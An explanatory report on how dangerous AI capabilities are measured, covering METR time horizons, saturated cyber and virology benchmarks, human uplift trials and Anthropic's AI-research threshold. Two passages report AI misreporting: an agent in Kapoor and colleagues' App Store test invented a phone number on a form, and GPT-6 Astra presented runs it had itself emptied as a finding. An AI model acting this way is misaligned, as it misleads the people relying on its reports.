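Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of solving every 12-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks around that length, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. Task lengths come from timing people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might need much less than 12 hours.

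### The margin of error grows as the long tasks run out

The estimates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became less certain as the models improved.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
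| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first three rows are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. METR later corrected a modelling mistake, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The upper end of the interval is still about twice the estimate for GPT-5 and more than five times the estimate for Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of METR's tasks, which left few hard enough to show its limit. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the width of the interval depends mostly on results at the task lengths where the model succeeds about half the time, and METR had few tasks that long. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, five take at least 16, and none takes more than 30. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were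 unreliable.

The shallow curve makes the shortage worse. With a β of 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon solves 50% of 12-hour tasks, and a model with twice that horizon solves 60%. If testers had 20 tasks of that length, the standard error of the success rate would be about 11 percentage points, more than the 10-point difference between the two models. They would need about 100 such tasks to bring it down to five points.

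Running the same tasks again does not narrow the error bars much, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's attempts at the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Adding new tasks does narrow the error bars. Until January 2026, METR had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks, it was 2.3 times.

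A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should look at the upper end of the interval. If the threshold were 40 hours, the best estimate for Opus 4.6 would be far below it, but METR's data could not exclude a horizon of 66 hours. The upper end is itself uncertain. Mythos Preview is the stronger model, yet the upper end of its interval is lower than Opus 4.6's, which suggests that both upper ends depend heavily on how the models happened to do on a few tasks.

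### How much the estimate depends on METR's choices

In March 2026, METR (2026) tested how much its time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 would change under other reasonable ways of analysing the same results. In one check, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than it had really done. Strangely, this lowered the estimate from 12 hours to nine.

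This happens because Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a very easy task, and the formula can account for such failures only by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the estimated time horizon. When METR removed the easy failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter length. A model can therefore improve and get a lower 50% time horizon, although the task length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds 80% of the time almost doubled in the same check.

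Excluding METR's public tasks, which a model might have seen in training, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate because the model was especially good at the kind of optimization problem those tasks contained. Both estimates are within METR's published interval, but a reader who sees only the 12-hour figure would think the measurement was much more precise than it is.

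The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. The largest values in a set of noisy measurements tend to be too high, so METR expects that most of its longest tasks are somewhat shorter than it recorded. One rough correction for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

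A different correction raises the time horizons. METR leaves out the attempts in which people failed, so a task that most people fail can look short because a few fast workers finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

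The rate of progress is more reliable than any single estimate, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out in comparisons between them. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. But if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, a possibility that remains untested, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the trend itself would be wrong.

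For a threshold, though, the level matters as well as the trend. A developer who knows that horizons double every four months, but doesn't know whether the current one is five hours or 66, cannot predict when a model will reach 100 hours. It would take a little over two months from 66 hours and about 17 months from five. The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to METR's data and found that they matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

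### The November 2026 update

METR replaced its saturated measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) introduced new, harder tasks and estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on those with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

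The new figure shows that measurement can continue after a test saturates. A few months earlier, METR could say little about any model with a horizon above 16 hours. But 27 hours on the new tasks is not directly comparable with 12 hours on the old ones. When METR revised its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, mostly because the tasks had changed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, describes these horizons as summaries of a specific benchmark, not universal constants of a model.

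METR also added tasks that require judgment. These are harder to score than code, which a program can check by running it, because people have to decide whether something like a research proposal is good, and they may disagree. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers did not find any of the designs clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are nevertheless improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

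The gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks probably comes from how developers train models. They reward correct answers, which works best where a computer can check them. Benchmark makers also choose tasks that a computer can check, so the tests that are easiest to build are likely to saturate first. A model may reach top scores on them well before it can do the untidy parts of a research job.

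Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the resulting error is enormous. He compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for their own internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of using METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The choice of 80% also matters, because when the curve is shallow, a small difference in reliability becomes a large difference in hours. His comparison is good evidence that a time horizon on tidy tasks does not carry over to ordinary work, but much weaker evidence about the size of the gap.

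### A score can rank models without measuring the distance between them

On METR's chart of time horizons, one model's increase from three minutes to 30 looks as large as a later model's increase from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, and let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long the task takes people. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. They found that it did so over most of the range, but barely rose between two minutes and 30 minutes. A model that could do the two-minute tasks could therefore do many of the half-hour ones with little further improvement, and its time horizon would rise sharply.

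To check that their curve was better and not just more flexible, Nguyen and Fithian split the tasks into five groups of related ones, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth. Their estimates beat the simpler ones on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes the estimates that matter for thresholds today. Future models are a more serious concern, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond 30 hours. There may be another flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder, and a developer who expected steady progress would be surprised by how quickly models' horizons lengthened across it.

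Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, takes the objection much further. He thinks benchmark scores are good for ranking, because a model that scores higher than another is probably better at the underlying ability. But in his view, a small difference in score could mean a huge difference in ability or almost none, on any benchmark and at any point on its scale. Measuring how fast AI is progressing, or whether progress is speeding up, requires a scale on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability, and Lewis argues that benchmarks don't provide one.

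If he is right, a developer can still argue that a new model is safe because it scores lower than an older one that proved safe, since that requires only a ranking. But calling a model "halfway to the threshold" would have no clear meaning, and a developer couldn't tell from the score whether a model five points below the threshold was close to it in capability or far from it.

METR's use of human time is the best available answer to Lewis, because an hour means the same thing outside the test. It gives a definite meaning to the statement that a model can do 12-hour tasks. But going from 12 hours to 24 may not take as much new ability as going from six to 12. In the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, equal steps in time were clearly unequal steps in difficulty. A threshold stated in hours would avoid most of the problem, but the published thresholds refer to weapons, attacks and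 the pace of research, so someone still has to judge how many hours of software work correspond to each.

### Cyber tests that ran out

Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions, was for a while a standard measure of AI hacking ability. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on it. The same model also found hundreds of serious flaws in real software, which no benchmark score had predicted. A weaker model that could solve all the Cybench challenges but find no new flaws in real code would have scored about the same.

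A near-perfect score still shows that the model can solve such puzzles. But a developer can no longer use Cybench to argue that a model is below a threshold or to track further progress. If the next model is ten times as good at finding flaws, its Cybench score may rise by a point or not at all.

Testers have responded with longer tasks. On its cyber ranges, the UK AI Security Institute counts how many steps of an attack a model completes. This count can distinguish between models that would get the same pass-or-fail mark, but it also has a maximum. Once a model completes every step, testers can still compare how often it succeeds, how much computing time it needs, and whether it can succeed against active defenders, but after that they need another range.

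Testing on real software has no such ceiling, because there is always more code to search, and it is much closer to what attackers do. However, nobody knows how many flaws the code contains, so the test can show that a model is dangerous but is of little use for showing that a model is harmless. If a model reports 500 genuine flaws, the tester knows that it can find at least 500 but not whether it missed 50 others or 50,000. If it reports none, the code may be sound.

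Unsolved mathematics problems used as tests have the same strengths and weaknesses, and one more limitation. After a model solves a problem and someone publishes the solution, later models may have seen it in training, so the problem is no longer a fair test for them. Testers can avoid this by giving several models a new batch of problems at the same time, but they need another batch for each round of testing. The same thing happens in cybersecurity when a company repairs a flaw and publishes the details.

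OpenAI has already placed Astra at its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, so it no longer needs to ask whether a harder puzzle set could still rule out danger.

### What harder tests cost

The obvious remedy for saturation is to keep writing harder tests, but in METR's approach the price rises with the abilities of the models. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks that take a person 32 hours each, and wanted two people to complete every one. The timing alone would take

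$$50 \times 2 \times 32 = 3{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

of skilled work, and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That leaves out the cost of inventing the tasks, checking them for loopholes and paying people who try and fail.

The best public models already had time horizons of 27 hours in November 2026. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would pass 32 hours within a month and reach about 100 hours by mid-2027. Fifty tasks of 100 hours would take 10,000 hours to time, and each person would need two and a half weeks of full-time work to finish one task.

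A million dollars is not much for a company that trains leading AI models. Time may be the harder constraint, because paying more cannot make a two-week task take two days, and few people can do the hardest tasks. METR published the enlarged version of its old task set on 29 January 2026. By 8 May, just over three months later, it was warning readers that the top of the scale was unreliable. AI could in principle lower the cost by writing the tests, but METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations suggests that models are not yet good enough at it.

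In early 2026, a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity forecast that no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced AI systems by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate. This would hold even if those systems lacked such capabilities.

METR's November tasks are some evidence against the forecast. They came out within seven months of the warning about the old set and produced a usable estimate well above the old set's ceiling. But the forecast covers all benchmarks from 2026, including these tasks. A suite that can measure 27 hours now would have to measure roughly 100 hours by mid-2027 to keep up. Unless it contains many tasks far longer than the best models can manage today, it will have the same trouble with its upper intervals as the old one. Tasks that require judgment may stay useful for longer,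 since models are weaker at them, but markers are also most likely to disagree on them.

A benchmark can also stop being useful for ruling out danger long before it saturates. The Virology Capabilities Test still has plenty of room to separate GPT-6.2 Astra from better models, but Astra already scores so far above expert virologists that no developer could plausibly use the test to argue that the model knows too little to help a novice. The forecast can therefore come true without models reaching the top of every test. They only have to score too high for the result to be reassuring, as they already do on the main virology benchmark. Many small models, however, will still score low enough on today's tests in 2027 for the results to help rule out danger.

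## From test tasks to real effects: trials with people and real work

A benchmark measures a model working alone on tidy tasks. Many thresholds concern what a person could do with the model's help, so the inability argument also depends on test results carrying over to real people and settings. Researchers can check this by running trials with people, or by giving models work that somebody needs done.

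### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much better or faster people do something with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers tend to use the word for dangerous gains in ability, while people who study work use it for any gain. It recommends that researchers specify the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison for the effect they are estimating. Changing any of these can change the result, since a chatbot may, for example, give a first-year student a great deal of uplift but give a professor none.

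Whether a model crosses an uplift threshold therefore depends on how much it helps people, which can differ from the quality of its answers. People get no uplift from excellent advice if they don't ask for it, don't believe it or can't carry it out, and even mediocre advice can give a lot of uplift to someone who would otherwise have quit on the first day.

Researchers often state uplift as a risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. A model that raises people's chance of success from 1% to 2% has a risk ratio of 2, and so does one that raises it from 40% to 80%. But if 100 people try, the first model adds one success on average and the second adds 40. A threshold defined only by the words "significantly help" leaves unclear whether the ratio or the number of extra successes matters.

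### How benchmarks err in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what a model will do in the world. They overstate it partly because developers can train on any task precise enough to go into a benchmark, and some platforms that run benchmarks are also used for training. Benchmarks also leave out complications such as unclear instructions and missing information. A written biology test doesn't measure manual skill, and because experts write the questions, the model never has to respond to a novice who describes the wrong problem.

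But a benchmark also leaves out ways a real user can help the model, such as continuing to try for weeks, rephrasing the question, getting it past a website's login page, or giving it better tools.

These errors do not reliably cancel out. A benchmark may make a model look too dangerous in the hands of an amateur in a laboratory, because it leaves out manual skill, and too safe in the hands of a skilled hacker, because it leaves out persistence and tools. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments, calls this mismatch between test results and real-world performance the evaluation gap. Researchers have to measure its size and direction separately for each threat.

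### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Few researchers have tried to measure the gap in a physical laboratory, and the early studies were mostly small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, describes a pilot in which employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein fragment, though they had never done such work before.

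The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

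The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a virus of a kind not known to cause disease, and measure RNA. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, but they got a goal for each one and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

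Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure as the number of people who completed all three middle tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

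The groups differed by one person on the main measure. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish as the others to more than two and a half times as likely.

The trial showed some signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group finished cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Its lead in cell culture was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. That comparison is weaker than comparing the full groups, because people who stay in a trial may differ from those who leave.

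Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that a novice with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with AI. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

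In the chat records, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, which may be why they did not help more. The AI users asked for their first materials sooner than the others and were right about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

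Some participants may not have used the models well. Two in five never uploaded a photograph, which a model needs to assess whether cells look healthy. However, participants who used AI more were not noticeably more successful at cell culture. This is weak evidence about whether heavier use would help, since those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

The trial was harder than real life in some ways and easier in others. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take a year. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to buy anything, set up equipment or avoid attention. They also did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

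### How many people a trial needs

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low completion rates. Active Site had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 participants finished, and with so few, even a large effect can look like chance.

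Statisticians estimate the number of people needed in each group, *n*, from the two success rates that the trial should be able to tell apart:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For completion rates of 5% and 10%:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475+0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

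A trial would need about 430 people in each group to detect a doubling in novices' success rate from 5% to 10%. With about 76 in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise from 5% to roughly 20%. If a model doubled the number of novices who can make a virus, that would be serious, but a trial of this size would probably miss it.

Larger trials are possible but expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 860 people would cost about $11 million.

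A trial needs fewer participants if more people can finish the task. Detecting a doubling from 25% to 50% takes only about 55 people in each group, because the difference is five times as large in percentage points. Designers could bring success rates closer to this range by giving people more time or by counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did in their later analysis. But intermediate steps are also proxy tasks, and a model that helps more people finish the first half of a project may not help more of them complete it.

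### What a null result on an old model says about a new one

A second problem is that a good trial takes longer than developers usually wait before releasing a model. Righetti, who helped run this trial, described its lessons in a note for METR (2026). The trial took a team of four more than a year, whereas a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out while the participants were in the laboratory.

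He proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, alongside benchmarks for every new model. The trials would show how far to trust the benchmarks run between them. This works only if a developer can correct a mistake. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, but it can't recall weights it has published.

Righetti thinks money is less of an obstacle than people assume, and that good staff, especially people who can organise a trial, are harder to find than funding. He puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but models now beat the experts on most of them within months, and after that a score no longer rules out much.

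Before the 2025 trial, experts disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. The trial measured a baseline of about 7% in eight weeks, which still applies when newer models are considered because it doesn't depend on which model the other group used. The trial's upper limit on uplift applies only to the models tested.

How much more a newer model would help depends on what held the novices back. A better chatbot may change little if the main problem was clumsy technique, but it could help far more if the problem was wrong DNA sequences and it got them right. The trial found evidence of both problems, and very few participants completed the assembly task, where the models made many of their mistakes. The null result is therefore weak evidence that a model from late 2026 is below a threshold for helping novices. It is stronger evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't prove a model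 is past such a threshold, since OpenAI's o3, one of the models the participants used, had already outscored most virologists on written questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift. They evidently don't expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory skill, perhaps because an attacker faces other obstacles too.

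Models help novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.42 for laboratory work, because it is a ratio of correct answers rather than completed tasks. But the contrast fits the view that much of the remaining difficulty for novices is in the physical work.

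*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial, which tested an Amazon model before its release. People with a little relevant education wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group had the model from the start, a second had only ordinary internet search, and a third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts marked the plans without knowing which group had written them.

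In some cases the experts rated the model's instructions as highly as those of a teacher with a PhD, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological attacks. Someone who judged only the instructions might have concluded that the model had passed the threshold in several areas. The trial measured written plans, so it does not show whether anyone could have carried them out, and it does not rule out uplift in the other areas.

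These trials provide little evidence about Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns teams of recent PhDs. Righetti expects trials with experts to be considerably harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and judging whether a new idea would work is harder than judging whether someone has followed an established procedure. He also warns that even a good trial may underestimate a model, because participants take time to learn how to use it and other people may later build tools that make it more useful. Since safeguards can take months to develop, he wants companies to have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

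### Developers who did not want to work without AI

Software is easier to study than biology because the work is legal and the people who do it are easy to find. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This surprised METR and many other experts because the best models at the time could solve about half the problems on a well-known programming benchmark.

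The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is mainly of historical interest. METR started a new round in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 others, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

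METR does not trust these numbers, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment worse. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

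A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers leave out even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will show a saving of 5%. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 38 hours to 19.1, a saving of about 50%. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

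Even the 50% figure depends on what the developer would have done without AI. Perhaps nobody would have spent 20 hours on the long task, in which case AI made the task worth doing rather than saving 18 hours. METR therefore distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. These can differ a lot. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they remembered how wrong developers had been about their own speed.

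METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

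This measures the advantage of one model over another rather than over having no AI, and it comes from a single task. But some thresholds call for a comparison between models. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, so a trial could in principle give one group a 2023 model and the other a current one.

### When passing the test is not doing the job

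SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch, or proposed code change, and automated tests check whether it works. The maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, may want more from a patch than passing those tests.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this 68%, so an approval rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests.

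Some of the rejected patches were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not really solve the problem. METR does not regard this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because each model had only one attempt, while a human developer would usually revise a patch after criticism. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

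Halving every benchmark score because of this result would be a mistake, particularly for cyberattacks. An attacker needs code that works and doesn't care whether it is tidy or follows conventions. Rejections for code that did not work are therefore evidence about danger, but rejections for poor style are not.

Faster coding also does not necessarily mean that a company produces much more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity more than they raised output. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that measures how fast one person writes code would not detect this.

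In October, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked their work by the standards it applies to its employees, whose work would have to meet every requirement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

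The failures were often errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the empty runs as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who knew the subject would probably have noticed the error at once, but someone relying on the model for expertise might not have.

Epoch tested newer models in November, and none of the six met its standard on any task, though Anthropic's Claude had improved. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index did not reflect the 17-point gap between them on this work. The models also tended to settle for their first attempt,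 and preferred their own output to better work by people.

The zero understates what models can do, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do and now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, the number of tasks that models pass will stay near zero however much they improve. The average score is more informative, and it rose 17 points from one Claude model to the next in under a month.

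The implications of such a result depend on whether the threshold concerns a model working alone or one helping a person. A model that meets 82% of the requirements cannot replace the employee, so the result bears on Anthropic's question of whether its models could replace its research staff. But the same model could save the employee, who can correct the other 18%, a lot of time. If the threshold concerns uplift, scoring the task as a failure may therefore miss a large effect.

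### Open-world evaluation and its costs

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluation, in which researchers study a few long, messy tasks closely instead of scoring hundreds of short ones. The tasks usually involve real users or services and would take a person days or weeks. People may step in when the model meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers then read the record of what the model did rather than relying on a single score.

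Kapoor and colleagues' test with Apple's app store cost about $1,000. The agent spent only $25 of that on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. It also invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms. A benchmark of programming skill would not have revealed this behavior, or that an agent could soon flood the store with apps. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them.

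The method has weaknesses, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. With only one or two runs, luck can matter more than any difference between two models, so the method is a poor way to rank them. Another team may not be able to repeat the test, because websites change and the answer may be online by the next year. Reviewers need expertise and a lot of time, because the record of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. The evaluations they surveyed cost from less than $100 to tens of thousands of dollars.

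The main limitation of open-world evaluations for thresholds is that they are much better at confirming a danger than at ruling it out, because a single failure shows very little, even after weeks of work. Some of the most important tests would also be unacceptable to run on real targets, such as letting a model attack a hospital to see whether it succeeds. A safer, similar test is to have the model search real software for flaws with the owner's permission. Anthropic did this with the Firefox browser, though mainly to fix the flaws rather than to measure the model.

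Human help makes the results harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to record every intervention, so that readers can tell how much of the work the model did. For a threshold about novices, it also matters whether a novice could have given the same help. A novice could have found a lost password for the agent, but if a biologist had to point out that an experiment had failed, a novice working with the same model might never have got past that point.

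## A threshold stated as a number: has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

A number seems to leave a developer and its critics less room to disagree about where a threshold lies than words such as "significant" and "severe". Anthropic's threshold for AI research comes closest to being stated as a number. The company counts it as met if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached a factor of two. In early November outside researchers who had seen its internal data estimated the factor at about two, with a wide margin of error. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on the models it expected to have.

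### What has to be measured

Applying the threshold takes three quantities: how fast capabilities are improving, how fast they would be improving without AI's help, and how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Nobody can observe the second, because there is no other Anthropic that does its research without AI. Researchers therefore estimate AI's share of the speed-up and work backwards. If progress is now *r* times as fast as it used to be, and AI caused a share *s* of the increase, then progress is faster than it would be without AI by a factor of

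$$\frac{r}{1+(1-s)(r-1)}$$

| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Speed-up over no AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | Speed-up over no AI, if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

A company can therefore move twice as fast as it used to but only 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. If AI causes only half of the increase, the company will never move twice as fast as it would without AI, however fast its progress becomes.

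Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double the rate of progress the company would have expected without much help from AI. That could mean the rate it would have forecast before AI was much use, which is close to the old pace, or the rate it would have today if its researchers stopped using AI. The first reading seems more natural, since the second would make the separate condition about AI's role almost redundant. But the choice of reading can determine whether a company has crossed the threshold, even though the threshold contains an exact number.

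### A survey of 16 people

In February 2026 Anthropic was asking the narrower question of whether its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so the company asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools.

Eleven thought this unlikely. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted those five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with rating the model so highly. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could replace the researcher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month rated the risk from automated research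 "very low".

Asking only the five again was a mistake even if all of them had misread the question. If a fifth of the answers in each direction were wrong, about two of the 11 reassuring answers were also wrong, and nobody checked for those errors.

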